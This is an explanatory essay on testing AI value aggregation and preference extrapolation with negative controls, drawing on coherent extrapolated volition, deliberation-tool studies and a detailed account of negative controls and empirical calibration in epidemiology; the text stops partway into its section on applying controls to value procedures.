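# Negative-control tests for value aggregation and preference extrapolation

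## Value aggregation, preference extrapolation and the difficulty of checking them

Value aggregation means combining the preferences or judgments of many people into one ranking, statement or decision, as an election does. Preference extrapolation means working out what someone would want if they knew more or had thought longer, as a doctor does when she considers what an unconscious patient would have chosen. Both practices are old, but they have become technical problems in artificial intelligence because developers must decide how a system should treat people who disagree, and because some theorists want future systems to act on people's considered wishes instead of passing ones.

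Value aggregation and preference extrapolation are also hard to check. One way to check them is with a negative control, a technique from the laboratory. A negative control is a case built so that a sound method should find nothing in it, while the suspected sources of error remain. If the method finds something anyway, it has a fault. To test a value procedure this way, a tester gives it material that contains no agreement and sees whether it reports any. There seems to be no established protocol for this, so a tester has to combine parts from epidemiology, choice modelling, survey research and the testing of language models.

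### Three policies and two boxes

Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, describe aggregation as turning a set of individual preferences into a collective ranking, much as officials count votes in an election. Suppose that nine residents of a town rank three ways to spend a budget surplus:

| Residents | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
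|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | tax rebate | bus route | library hours |
| 3 | library hours | bus route | tax rebate |
| 2 | bus route | library hours | tax rebate |

If the town counts first choices, the rebate comes first with four votes, the library second with three and the bus route last with two. Comparing the policies in pairs reverses that order, because the bus route beats the rebate by five to four and the library by six to three, and the library beats the rebate by five to four. If a runoff drops the bus route and passes its two votes to the library, the library wins. The ballots are the same in all three cases. The group's ranking therefore depends on both the ballots and the rule, and someone who saw only the final ranking could not tell how much each had contributed.

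The standard example of extrapolation comes from the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004). A man called Fred faces two boxes, one of which contains a diamond. He wants the diamond and asks for box A because he guesses it is there, but it is in box B. Yudkowsky calls Fred's choice of box A his decision and his underlying wish for box B his volition. A friend who knows where the diamond is, but hands over box A because Fred asked for it, has obeyed Fred without helping him. To extrapolate Fred's volition, the friend asks what Fred would choose if his one mistaken belief were corrected.

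This case is easy because Fred can open the box and confirm the result. Yudkowsky then makes it harder by supposing that Fred is a hunter-gatherer who has never heard of computers, and asking what code he would want a benevolent AI to run. Fred would need years of education to have an opinion, different possible future Freds would probably write different programs, and today's Fred might not recognise any of them as himself. Yudkowsky calls this gap "distance". Fred would readily agree with a short-distance conclusion once someone explained it to him, but he would find a long-distance one incomprehensible. His approval therefore becomes less useful as a test the further the extrapolation goes.

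Coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) is the most ambitious proposal to extrapolate and aggregate preferences at once. Yudkowsky proposed it as the goal for a superintelligent AI. The AI would act on what people would want if they "knew more, thought faster", came closer to their own ideals and had matured further in one another's company, and it would act only where those wishes agree. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later exposition, suggests that nearly everyone, so extrapolated, might want not to be used as raw material for paperclips, while people might never agree on pizza toppings. The AI should then prevent the first outcome and not intervene in the choice of toppings. Arbital advises against CEV as the goal of a first advanced AI, partly because terms such as "know more" are complicated and value-laden. *Positive Alignment*, a 2026 paper on AI and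 human flourishing, goes further and does not assume that human flourishing extrapolates to one coherent endpoint.

Much therefore depends on convergence, a procedure's report that different people, starting points or runs lead to the same answer. Under coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), convergence is the condition for the AI to act.

### No answer key

Alexander and Kling (2026) write in *Validity Without Ground Truth* that "accuracy is undefined" for questions with no recorded correct answer, such as what a policy is worth or how to weigh competing values. Economists who put a price on clean rivers have faced this problem for decades. They test whether survey answers are coherent, for instance by checking that support for a policy falls as its cost rises. Alexander and Kling gave a published survey on water quality to six language models, casting each as an adviser to a household. Claude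 Haiku 4.5 voted yes in all 600 draws of the first round, even when the policy cost $3,000 a year for five years and the household earned $75,000. Because its votes did not change with the price, they carry almost no information about what clean water is worth. The cause could be as trivial as the layout of the question, since Alexander and Kling had not yet swapped the order of the "Yes" and "No" options. The two newest models passed every such test that the researchers could score, which shows that their answers are coherent but not whether they are right.

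An apparently simple way to check an aggregation of people's values is to ask those people about the result. In OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), about 1,000 people in 19 countries ranked four possible chatbot answers to each of a series of value-laden prompts. Researchers and a language model then turned the rankings and participants' written reasons into proposed changes to the Model Spec, the document that sets out how OpenAI's models should behave. OpenAI acknowledged that the ground truth would require asking people directly about each proposed change and its consequences, which it did not do. It also noted that its choice of prompts shaped the feedback, and that the automated version of the procedure could give different results with a different base model.

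Asking again helps only if the answers express preferences. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) doubt that they always do. RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback) is the common method of training a language model on people's ratings of its answers. Survey researchers have known since the 1960s that many people will answer a question they have no opinion on, to be polite or to avoid seeming ignorant, and give a different answer months later. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the least consistent raters from existing data, the majority verdict on whether content was harmful flipped for 18.6% of prompts. Many majorities therefore depended on inconsistent raters, though this doesn't show which verdicts were correct.

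Extrapolation is harder to check than aggregation because the wiser and better-informed Fred, whose answer would settle the matter, does not exist. Yudkowsky acknowledges, "I cannot tell you specifically the right answer." *Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* (2026) notes that people can already check accuracy and competence against the outside world, but cannot check the output of CEV this way.

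Yudkowsky considered having the programmers appoint a "Last Judge", someone tolerant and broad-minded, to look at the future the AI had worked out and decide only whether to proceed or stop. He was uneasy about this because an American of 1800 who saw the America of 2000 would recoil from much of it, including changes that later generations count as moral progress. A judge's horror is therefore weak evidence that the extrapolation failed, since the judge could be wrong instead. Arbital restates the dilemma with ancient Greeks, who would be tempted to overrule the result if they looked at it and saw no glorious deaths in battle. But if they refused to look, they might not notice a programming mistake that would turn their world into paperclips.

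A procedure does not necessarily do what it is called. Yudkowsky remarks that one could use the label "extrapolating Fred's volition" for a process that imagines Fred replaced by a potted plant and decodes the waving of the leaves.

### Agreement that the procedure makes

A faulty procedure is hard to detect without known answers to check it against, because its output is often reasonable and agreeable rather than absurd or contradictory. In these cases, the agreement comes from the procedure itself.

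The Habermas Machine, a Google DeepMind system that looks for common ground in a group, takes each member's written opinion and generates a number of candidate statements, for example 32. A second model predicts how each member would rank the candidates, a voting rule combines the predicted rankings, and the system returns the winner. Tessler and colleagues describe this as a simulated election. Participants in the original experiments endorsed the winning statements more than statements written by human mediators, which is evidence that the system is useful. But the system picks a winner whether or not the group has anything in common, so the existence of a winner is not evidence of common ground.

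A later OpenAI project has a similar feature. *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) collected criteria for good chatbot answers to contested prompts, about 15 per prompt, and some of them clash. For a question about polygyny in rural Senegal, one criterion rules out moral or religious commentary unless the user asks for it, and another calls for Islamic context. The team then distilled each prompt's criteria into a "core" of up to four that were highly rated and compatible with one another. About 95% of prompts ended with four. The core criteria are compatible because the team selected them to be, and Hitzig and colleagues caution that the core often reflects the dominant views among their participants. Someone who read only the core would have little idea that the prompts were contested.

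The statistical model that learns from ratings can hide disagreement in much the same way. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that reward models, the programs that score a language model's answers during training, typically learn to predict the majority label and compress it into one number, which doesn't show whether the raters were nearly unanimous or nearly tied. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) found that summaries written by language models also tend to under-represent minority stances. *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (2026) adds the concern that these summaries are sensitive to the order of the contributions, which has nothing to do with what anyone believes.

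A facilitator can change a group's conclusion without changing its measured agreement. In *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (Parisi, Thain and colleagues, 2026), 879 people in groups of three discussed how to divide real money among charities, five minutes at a time. AI facilitators did not significantly raise agreement within the groups, but in an exploratory analysis they shifted some charities' shares by up to 5.5 percentage points. Participants preferred the facilitated discussions and reported more trust in the process under the same conditions in which the facilitator was steering the result. An agreement score or a satisfaction survey would not have detected this steering.

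Human moderators have the same power. *Participatory Decision Making* (Spada and Vreeland, 2010) studied a class of 107 students who voted on their own writing and exam requirements after discussion in small groups. The follow-up journal article, *Who Moderates the Moderators?* (Spada and Vreeland, 2013), found that moderators could significantly change participants' attitudes and behaviour even when they voiced views in only a constrained way.

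Language-model agents also tend to agree with one another, most clearly on a task that has a right answer. In the Wason task, people see four cards and must choose which to turn over to test a rule. In *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task*, Shao (2026) replayed recorded discussions of this task by 100 human groups, using groups of language-model agents. Each agent started from the answer that one human participant had given before the discussion. Of the 45 human groups in which every person had spoken, 51.1% ended in full agreement. The corresponding agent groups did so in 85.2% of cases when the model ran in its ordinary chat mode and 95.6% in its reasoning mode.

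Shao then stopped the agents from seeing one another's messages. Full agreement in chat mode fell from 87% to 31%, so most of that agreement had come from the agents reading each other's messages. In reasoning mode it fell only from 100% to 91%, presumably because copies of one model tend to reach the same answer on their own. When Shao replaced the familiar letters and numbers on the cards with words such as "maple" and "lantern", 98.7% of the reasoning-mode groups still agreed completely, and 74% of all groups agreed on a wrong answer. Shao could count those errors because the task has a solution, whereas the same near-unanimity on a question of values would have looked like success.

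### What a laboratory does about it

Biologists routinely face a version of this problem, and *Negative Controls* (Lipsitch, Tchetgen Tchetgen and Cohen, 2010) explains their answer with a laboratory example. Suppose a biologist suspects that a cytokine, an immune signalling molecule, helps neutrophils, a type of white blood cell, kill bacteria. She puts all three in a dish and the bacteria die. The cytokine may be responsible, but a contaminated reagent or rough handling could also have killed them.

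She has three ways to find out. She can leave out an essential ingredient, such as the neutrophils; if the bacteria die anyway, something else is killing them. She can inactivate the ingredient she thinks is active, for example with an antibody that blocks the cytokine, and keep everything else in the dish the same. Or she can test for an effect that her proposed mechanism could not produce, such as the death of a microbe that neutrophils cannot kill. In all of these dishes, the mechanism is absent or cannot produce the effect, but the contaminant and the rough handling remain, so a positive result must come from them or some other fault.

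This method is attractive for questions of value because the biologist needs to know so little. She needs one case in which she can be confident that the right result is nothing, but she doesn't need the true answer about the cytokine or a complete list of what might have gone wrong. Epidemiologists have applied the same reasoning to studies in which nobody controls who receives what. *Negative controls and how to use them*, a recent guidance paper, still defines the term using the framework of Lipsitch and colleagues.

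An assay that never detects anything would also pass these tests. Laboratories therefore add a positive control, a case with a known effect that a working method should detect. *Conceptualizing Experimental Controls Using the Potential Outcomes Framework* (Hunter, Koenig and Bind, 2025) describes a search for compounds that stop bacteria from forming biofilm, a protective layer that can make them more resistant to antibiotics. Some wells on the plate receive an antibiotic known to block biofilm completely, while others receive no compound, so biofilm should grow unhindered. If either set gives an unexpected result, the results for the new compounds may be unreliable. The paper also reports a brain stimulation study in which the negative control failed. Healthy volunteers who received no intervention should have shown no short-term change in motor learning, but the accuracy of some changed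 significantly. This made it harder to attribute any similar change in the treated group to the stimulation.

Coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) already has something close to a positive control. If an algorithm for CEV reported that people have no coherent wish to avoid being eaten by a paperclip-making machine, Arbital's advice is to suspect the algorithm. A negative control, a case where the procedure should find nothing, is harder to supply. Pizza toppings are not a safe choice, because nothing guarantees that wiser and better-informed people would still disagree about them. A procedure that reported universal agreement on mushrooms might be correct. A biologist knows that her control dish contains no neutrophils because she left them out. A tester of value procedures needs the same kind of assurance about people's values, and so has to identify a suitable negative control before running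 any test.

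## How negative controls catch bias in epidemiology

Epidemiologists usually cannot remove a suspected cause to see what happens without it. They study people who chose for themselves whether to smoke or get vaccinated, and who already differed when the study began. Confounding arises when another factor affects both the suspected cause and the outcome, as when frail people skip a vaccine and also die sooner. Selection bias arises when the way people enter or leave a study creates a link that does not exist in the wider population. Recall bias arises when ill people remember their past differently from healthy people, perhaps because they have spent years wondering what made them ill.

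Researchers can adjust for a confounder if they measured it. Negative controls are mainly useful for detecting bias from confounders that nobody measured, though they can also expose faults in a questionnaire or in the analysis.

### The two conditions

An epidemiologist can repeat her analysis with the real outcome replaced by a negative-control outcome, which the suspected cause cannot affect. She can also replace the suspected cause with a negative-control exposure, which cannot affect the real outcome. In either case she changes nothing else. If she still finds an association, the causal effect she was looking for cannot explain it.

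Lipsitch and colleagues, who popularized the term in epidemiology, set two conditions for a valid control. The substitute must have no causal link to the variable it is tested against, so the researcher knows that the true effect is zero. It must also be subject to the same biases as the variable it replaces, so that whatever distorts the association under study also distorts the control association.

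For confounding, Lipsitch and colleagues state the shared-bias condition in terms of U, the uncontrolled common causes of exposure and outcome. They call a control outcome "U-comparable" to the real outcome if, as nearly as possible, the same common causes link it to the exposure. If U is frailty, the control outcome must be something frail people suffer more often.

It is hard to meet both conditions at once. Schuemie, Ryan and colleagues (2014), in *Interpreting observational studies*, give the last digit of a person's zip code as an example of a bad control for a study of diet. The digit causes no disease, but it is effectively random, so no bias will affect it. They would rather use other foods. A control that closely resembles the real variable, however, may have a causal link. In a study of flu vaccine and winter deaths, heart attacks would share most of the confounders, but influenza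 can bring on a heart attack, so the vaccine might prevent some. If vaccinated people had fewer heart attacks, a researcher would not know whether the difference came from bias or from the vaccine.

The study design often determines whether researchers replace the exposure or the outcome. A case-control study starts from people who have a disease and compares their past with that of people who do not. Bots and colleagues point out in their 2026 guidance, *Negative controls and how to use them*, that a control outcome in such a study would require a new set of patients, whereas researchers can test a control exposure in the sample they already have.

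### Flu vaccine and deaths before the flu season

Many observational studies had reported that older people who got the flu vaccine were much less likely to die during flu season than those who didn't. *Evidence of bias in estimates of influenza vaccine effectiveness in seniors* (Jackson et al., 2006) checked this using eight years of records on 72,527 people aged 65 and over. The negative control was the period before flu season. A flu vaccine can prevent flu deaths only while flu is circulating, so vaccinated and unvaccinated people should have died at the same rate during that period.

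The results below are relative risks for vaccinated people compared with unvaccinated people, with 95% confidence intervals. A relative risk of 1 means no difference, and 0.39 means that vaccinated people had 39% of the risk that unvaccinated people had.

| Period | Death from any cause | Hospital stay for pneumonia or influenza |
|---|---|---|
| Before flu season | 0.39 (0.33–0.47) | 0.72 (0.59–0.89) |
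| During flu season | 0.56 (0.52–0.61) | 0.82 (0.75–0.89) |
| After flu season | 0.74 (0.67–0.80) | 0.95 (0.85–1.07) |

The vaccine appeared most effective before flu had begun to circulate, when it could not have been preventing flu deaths. Jackson and colleagues concluded that relatively healthy people were more likely to get vaccinated, and that this bias was large enough to explain all of the apparent benefit in winter. The vaccine may still have saved lives, but these figures can't show that it did.

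The researchers tried the usual remedy of adjusting for the diagnoses in patients' medical records, but this moved the estimates further from 1 in every period. A likely reason is that people with a diagnosed heart or lung disease see doctors often and so have more chances to get the vaccine, which makes vaccinated people look sicker on paper than they are. Medical records are a worse guide to who can no longer get out of bed. A study of pneumonia patients by Eurich and colleagues, which HealthDay reported, fits this explanation. Outside the flu season, vaccinated patients had lower odds of dying than unvaccinated patients (an odds ratio of 0.45) after adjustment for age, sex and other illnesses. When the researchers also adjusted for socioeconomic status and how well patients could function, the odds ratio rose to 0.81 and was no longer statistically significant.

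Jackson's group also tested an outcome that has little to do with flu in any season, hospital stays for injury or trauma. Lipsitch and colleagues report that vaccinated people had fewer of these as well. Frail people fall more often, so we would expect this result if frailty were the hidden confounder. The injury result is valuable because it does not depend on the same assumption as the seasonal one. Even if a little flu circulates in autumn, that would hardly explain fewer hospital stays for injury.

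Researchers have reused the idea of testing for an effect before a vaccine can act. *Sensitivity analysis for causality in observational studies for regulatory science* describes a study of COVID-19 vaccines in US veterans, in which infection during the first 10 days after vaccination can serve as the control outcome. If a method estimates that the vaccine changes the infection rate in those 10 days, it is biased.

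### Why the bias does not divide out

The control can't reliably correct the estimate, because the result depends on which control period the researcher uses. Suppose the ratio of 0.39 before the flu season is pure bias, and the winter ratio of 0.56 is the same bias multiplied by the real effect of the vaccine. Dividing 0.56 by 0.39 gives 1.44, which would mean the vaccine increases the risk of death by 44%. But the period after the season is also a control, and dividing 0.56 by its ratio of 0.74 gives 0.76, a 24% reduction.

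The division fails because the bias fades with time. In an invented example, 10,000 people receive a vaccine that has no effect and another 10,000 go unvaccinated. Anyone in ordinary health has a 0.4% chance of dying in each three-month period. The groups differ only in that 100 of the unvaccinated are already terminally ill in October. In each period, 60% of the remaining terminally ill people die.

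- In the first period about 100 unvaccinated people die, 60 of them from the terminally ill group, against 40 vaccinated people. The relative risk is 0.40.
- Only 40 terminally ill people enter the second period, and 24 of them die. The relative risk rises to 0.62.
- In the third period there are 16 left, about 10 of whom die, and the relative risk reaches 0.80.

These figures are close to the 0.39, 0.56 and 0.74 that Jackson and colleagues observed, even though the vaccine in the example has no effect. NBC New York's *Flu Vaccine*, a news report on the study, adds that the risk of death was lowest before the flu season and rose through winter and summer in every year the team examined. One would expect this pattern if the sickest people skip the vaccine each autumn and then die over the following months.

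To correct the winter estimate, a researcher would need to know the size of the bias in winter, which neither control measures. She could guess that it lay midway between the two controls' ratios, 0.39 and 0.74. Their geometric mean is 0.54, which would give a corrected ratio of 1.04, or almost no effect. But the bias may not fade at a steady rate. The vaccine may also have a small effect on the later control. If it did save frail people in winter, more of them would be alive in the vaccinated group in spring, and their deaths would push the ratio towards 1.

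This kind of correction assumes that the control and the real association are biased by exactly the same amount. Penning de Vries and Groenwold (2023), in *Negative controls*, call this assumption "bias equivalence" and consider it "restrictive and probably unrealistic". A much weaker assumption is enough to detect bias, namely that the same hidden factor affects both the control and the real association.

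Correcting for bias with a negative control can make the bias worse. In one simple method, difference-in-differences, a researcher subtracts the association found for the control outcome from the association being studied. Suppose that people who take a supplement score 10 points higher than others on a fitness test, and 4 points higher on a control outcome that the supplement cannot affect. The corrected effect is 6 points. This is right only if the hidden differences between the groups add the same 4 points to both measures. If they add just 1 point to the fitness score, the true effect is 9 points, and the correction increases the error from 1 point to 3.

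More elaborate methods relax this assumption but add others. In the control outcome calibration approach, the researcher tries possible sizes for the supplement's effect. She subtracts each from the scores of the people who took it, to reconstruct what they would have scored without it. At the right size, people with equal reconstructed scores should do equally well on the control outcome, whether or not they took the supplement. This works only if the reconstructed score captures all the hidden differences that matter and, in the basic version, if the supplement helps everyone by the same amount. Penning de Vries and Groenwold show that ordinary random error in measuring the outcome is enough to bias the answer. Other researchers combine a control exposure with a control outcome and treat them as two imperfect measures of the hidden factor. In some of the settings Penning de Vries and Groenwold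 examined, this left considerably more bias than ignoring the hidden factor would have.

### Broken arms and barely used sprays

Control exposures work the other way round. The outcome stays the same, and the researcher substitutes a cause that could not have produced it.

*Selective association of multiple sclerosis with infectious mononucleosis* (Zaadstra, Chorus and colleagues, 2008) investigated whether childhood infections raise the risk of multiple sclerosis, a disease in which the immune system damages the nerves. The researchers sent a questionnaire to 2,877 patients and 2,673 other people in the Netherlands, asking what illnesses they had before the age of 25. People with a serious illness may search their memories harder than healthy people do, which would create recall bias. The researchers therefore also asked about a broken arm, concussion and tonsillectomy, none of which they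 believed to cause multiple sclerosis.

Schuemie notes in *Method Validity*, a textbook chapter on checking study methods, that two of these three probes had statistically significant associations with the disease. The probes also gave the researchers a baseline for the other items on the form. Measles, mumps, rubella and chickenpox had odds ratios between 1.14 and 1.42. The irrelevant probes had similar values, so there was no reason to treat the four infections as risk factors, though without the probes they might have looked like modest ones. Infectious mononucleosis, or glandular fever, had an odds ratio of 2.22, well above all of these.

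The probes make recall bias an unlikely explanation for the mononucleosis result, but they can't exclude it. Earlier studies had suggested a link between mononucleosis and multiple sclerosis, and a patient who had heard of it might try harder to remember a bad sore throat at 16 than a broken arm at 10. In that case the probes would show only part of the recall bias in the mononucleosis result.

A better comparison group can remove some of this bias in advance. The blog Multiple Sclerosis Research (2012) sets the Dutch result beside a Canadian study by Ramagopalan and colleagues, who compared 14,362 patients with 7,671 patients' spouses. Women knew more about their past illnesses than men. Most people with multiple sclerosis are women, so many of the spouses would have been men. A comparison that ignored sex could have made almost any childhood illness look like a cause, so the researchers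 analysed men and women separately. Measles, mumps, rubella and chickenpox then showed no significant association with the disease, while mononucleosis had an odds ratio of 2.06, close to the Dutch figure.

Stored blood samples avoid the problem of memory. *Longitudinal analysis reveals high prevalence of Epstein-Barr virus associated with multiple sclerosis* (2022) reports a 32-fold increase in the risk of multiple sclerosis after infection with Epstein-Barr virus, which causes mononucleosis. Technology Networks' *Multiple Sclerosis Is Likely Caused by a Virus* explains that the study used cytomegalovirus as a negative control. Like Epstein-Barr, cytomegalovirus spreads through saliva and has infected most of the world's population. If some habit or circumstance raised the risk of both saliva-borne viruses and multiple sclerosis, cytomegalovirus should have been associated with the disease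 too, but it wasn't. Cytomegalovirus has far more in common with the suspected cause than a broken arm does, so its null result is more informative.

A control exposure can also be a dose too small to matter. Pharmacy Times' *Treating Nasal Congestion May Prevent Asthma Attacks* (2002) reported that people with asthma who received steroid nasal sprays had 30% fewer emergency visits for asthma than those who did not, after researchers adjusted for age, sex and other medication. Suissa and Ernst (2005), in *Bias in observational study of the effectiveness of nasal corticosteroids in asthma*, suspected that the method of analysis was biased. They applied it to 20,173 patients in Saskatchewan, 1,849 of whom were hospitalized for asthma. Among patients who had collected no more than one canister of spray a year, the odds ratio for hospitalization was 0.47, but so little medicine is very unlikely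 to have halved the odds. When they extended the study to five years, the ratio fell to 0.33.

The fault was in how the method counted time. It classed patients as treated for the whole study if they collected a spray at any point, and it stopped following them at their first hospital stay. A patient who collected her first canister in the ninth month must have stayed out of hospital for the first eight, or her follow-up would have ended and she would have counted as untreated. Yet the method included those eight months in her treated time. Epidemiologists call this "immortal time" because the patient cannot have the outcome during it. A longer study leaves room for more of it, which probably explains why the effect grew over five years.

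Suissa and Ernst found that 44% of the time counted as treated came before treatment began. The method gave a rate ratio of 0.57 for any use of the sprays, but when they counted patients as treated only from their first prescription, the ratio rose to 1.13 and the benefit disappeared. Adjusting for patients' characteristics would not have fixed this, because the error came from counting untreated time as treated.

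### Judging a result against many controls

Two or three controls can show that a study is biased, but they give a poor idea of how much the bias varies between questions. Schuemie and colleagues therefore used dozens. They used new data to repeat published studies of two possible drug side effects: liver injury from isoniazid, a tuberculosis drug, and bleeding in the stomach and upper gut from sertraline, an antidepressant. The original researchers had studied sertraline with two different designs.

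They wanted to use drugs that do not cause these side effects as controls. They rejected any drug if its American product label mentioned the side effect, a standard reference book listed the drug as a cause, or they found a study showing that it was one. This left 37 drugs for liver injury and 67 for bleeding, of which 34 and 46 had enough data to use. Schuemie cautions in his chapter that scientists rarely publish evidence that a drug does not cause something, so a researcher has to infer it from a lack of reports, which is weak evidence if the drug is new and few people have studied it.

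A p-value is the probability of getting a result at least as extreme as the observed one if there were no effect. Researchers usually call a result significant if its p-value is below 0.05, so about 5% of drugs with no effect should appear significant by chance. In the case-control study of bleeding, 33 of the 46 control drugs (72%) appeared significantly harmful. The other design for bleeding compared each patient's time on a drug with the same patient's time off it, which should have removed many differences between people. It also gave 33 false positives out of 46, though for a partly different set of drugs. In the liver study, 17 of 34 controls appeared significantly harmful or protective. Schuemie and colleagues had chosen studies they considered excellent, so they concluded that the problem is intrinsic to observational research.

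Their remedy, empirical calibration, replaces the assumption that harmless drugs give results centred on "no effect" with a measurement of what harmless drugs actually give. The researcher runs the study on every control and takes the logarithm of each result, so that doubling and halving a risk count as equally large. She then fits a normal curve, which has a mean μ and a standard deviation σ. This curve is the empirical null distribution. If the real result has a logarithm y and a standard error τ, she computes

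z = (y − μ) / √(σ² + τ²)

and reads the p-value from z as usual. The ordinary test is the special case in which μ and σ are both zero, meaning that the study has no bias.

Suppose a study finds a relative risk of 1.8 for migraine among people who eat a food additive. The logarithm of 1.8 is 0.59 and the standard error is 0.15, so the ordinary test gives a z of 3.9 and a p-value of about 0.0001. The researchers then run the same study on eight additives known to be harmless and get relative risks of 1.0, 1.2, 1.3, 1.4, 1.5, 1.6, 1.8 and 2.1. The logarithms of these have a mean of 0.37, equivalent to a relative risk of 1.45, and a standard deviation of 0.23. Calibrating the original result against them gives a z of 0.8 and a p-value of 0.44, so a relative risk of 1.8 is unremarkable for this study. In practice, eight controls are too few, and the full method also allows for sampling error in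 each control, which this example ignores.

Sertraline's association with bleeding also lost statistical significance after calibration, with its p-value rising from less than 0.001 to 0.71. The control drugs in the case-control study had a mean of 0.90 on the logarithmic scale, so a typical harmless drug appeared to multiply the odds of bleeding by about 2.5, which is more than sertraline's odds ratio of 2.2. The isoniazid result remained significant after calibration, with a p-value of 0.01, because its odds ratio was 4.0 and the controls in that study, though widely scattered, centred close to 1.

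To check the method, Schuemie and colleagues treated each control as if it were the suspected drug and calibrated it against the rest. False alarms fell to 2 of 34 in the liver study, and to 5 of 46 and 3 of 46 in the two bleeding studies.

Epidemiologists still use the method. In a 2026 study, *Psychological stress documentation and subsequent risk of chronic inflammatory skin diseases*, 10 of 22 control outcomes passed a strict significance threshold before calibration. Afterwards, none of them did, and neither did any of the eight skin diseases. The bias was small, typically about 6% in either direction, but a large data set can make the ordinary margin of error so narrow that even a trivial bias looks significant.

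Some researchers use large sets of controls to judge a method in general. *Method Validity* describes a public benchmark of 200 negative controls, on which most methods in most settings gave far too many false positives. *A plea to stop using the case-control design in retrospective database studies* bases its case against the design on at least 35 control exposures for each study it replicates.

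### The cost in missed effects

Calibration makes it harder for any result to reach significance, including a correct one. In the food additive example, a relative risk has to reach about 2.5 to count as significant. If the additive actually raises the risk of migraine by 50%, the study will on average report a relative risk of 1.45 × 1.5, or about 2.2, and will miss the effect about 70% of the time. An unbiased study with the same sample size would miss it about 25% of the time.

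Collecting more data barely helps, because a larger sample reduces τ, the random error, but not σ, the spread of the bias. Even with infinitely many participants, the additive would need a relative risk of about 2.3.

Schuemie and colleagues accept that the method will probably end up "vastly increasing the number of type II errors", or missed true effects. They also estimated how it would change the published literature, using effect estimates extracted from 4,970 abstracts. Of these estimates, 82% were significant by the ordinary test. If the studies' bias averaged zero but varied modestly between them, only 38% of the estimates would remain significant, so more than half of the significant findings would drop out. This is a projection, since Schuemie and colleagues had no controls for those studies and had to assume the size of their bias. The findings that drop out would not necessarily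 be false, because some would be true effects that researchers cannot distinguish from the study's errors.

Researchers can measure how often a method misses real effects by building positive controls out of negative ones. Schuemie gives the example of ingrown nails among people taking ACE inhibitors, a class of blood-pressure drug that does not cause them. Adding one simulated case for every ingrown nail recorded during treatment creates a data set in which the drug doubles the risk. Researchers must assign the simulated cases to the sort of patients who already tend to have ingrown nails, because otherwise the new cases would be free of confounding and the method would look better than it is. In Schuemie's example study of these drugs, the method missed 18% of these simulated effects.

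The negative controls in that study showed almost no bias, so calibration changed almost nothing. The drugs' known link with angioedema, a dangerous swelling under the skin, remained highly significant. How much calibration weakens a finding therefore depends on the quality of the study. Schuemie and colleagues would ideally like designs good enough that the controls only confirm that the bias is gone.

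### How a control can mislead

A null result on a negative control is weaker evidence against bias than it looks, because the control may have too little data. If a control outcome has a relative risk of 1.05 with a confidence interval from 0.6 to 1.8, it is compatible with no bias and also with a bias large enough to explain most published findings. Penning de Vries and Groenwold add that a large sample does not fully solve this, since a small bias in the control can accompany a substantial one in the association being studied. For example, ruling out a bias above 3% in the control does not rule out a 30% bias in that association.

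Biases can also cancel in the negative control but not in the outcome being studied. Suppose health-conscious people get the flu vaccine more often, which on its own would make injuries look 20% rarer among the vaccinated. Suppose people who see their doctor very often also get it more, which on its own would make injuries look 25% more common. Together, these biases give a relative risk of injury of 0.8 × 1.25 = 1, so the control shows no bias. If the first bias instead makes deaths look 40% rarer among the vaccinated, and the second still adds 25%, a useless vaccine will have a relative risk of death of 0.6 × 1.25 = 0.75.

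A negative control can also give a false alarm if it has a confounder of its own. Suppose the clinics that promote vaccination most also run good programmes to prevent falls. Vaccinated patients would then have fewer injuries for a reason that has little to do with their risk of dying from other causes, and a researcher might reject a sound estimate of the vaccine's effect on deaths.

Negative controls are poor at finding errors that hide real effects. If a clerk records vaccinations carelessly, so that the vaccinated and unvaccinated groups are partly mixed up, a real benefit will look smaller than it is. A negative control has no real effect to shrink, so it will still show no effect despite the error. Bots and colleagues suggest positive controls for this kind of error.

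All of these problems stem from the assumption of a shared bias structure. A clean control supports the real result only to the extent that the same hidden factors affect both, and researchers cannot test this directly because they cannot observe those factors. Schuemie thinks nobody has the knowledge needed to meet this condition. He argues that real confounding is far more complicated than epidemiologists' diagrams of it, and that even if someone knew its structure, a control with exactly the same confounders and no causal effect probably wouldn't exist. He therefore prefers to use 50 to 100 varied controls, hoping that together they represent most of the biases that could affect the real question.

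This makes the assumption easier to believe but does not remove it. For example, depressed people may drink more than others, and alcohol can cause stomach bleeding. If none of the control drugs goes mainly to heavy drinkers, adding more such drugs will not help to judge sertraline. Gruber and Tchetgen Tchetgen argue in *Limitations of empirical calibration of p-values using observational data* (2016) that the method is valid only if the bias in the real result comes from a normal distribution that the researcher can estimate correctly. According to Bots and colleagues, calibrated p-values are no more reliable than ordinary ones when the controls fail to represent the relevant biases. They also report that calibration works best when unmeasured confounding is the main worry and the controls share the bias structure of the real variable, which is close to the condition Schuemie hoped to do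 without.

Since no test can confirm that a negative control shares the bias of the variable it replaces, researchers have to argue that it does, and they rarely do. Bots and colleagues cite a review of 184 papers that used negative controls, of which only 4.3% gave such an argument and 43.5% did not specify which type of bias they were trying to address. Without this information, a reader cannot tell whether a null result from the control means that the study is sound or that the control is irrelevant.

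Under the guidance, before seeing any results, researchers should name the bias they suspect, say which way it would push the estimate, and define what they will count as a null result. They should also consider beforehand whether they have enough data to detect a bias that matters. If they have several controls, they can rank them in advance by how well each meets the assumptions. The ranking helps if the controls disagree. Averaging them could hide bias, because an upward error in one can cancel a downward error in another.

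## What counts as a control and what counts as a pass

A value procedure takes in what people say they want and returns a report. The tester needs to know whether any agreement in the report came from the people or from the procedure. The two epidemiological designs apply only by analogy, because a value procedure has no exposure or outcome. The people's shared values stand in for the exposure, which is the suspected cause, and the reported agreement stands in for the outcome. A tester can either replace the values with a control input or keep the people and ask them a control question.

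### Changing the data or changing the question

Suppose a city collects comments from 500 residents about what its parks should be for. A language model drafts a statement of shared priorities, and a second model predicts what share of residents would approve of it. The first model revises the statement until predicted approval reaches 80%, and the city then announces that its residents agree.

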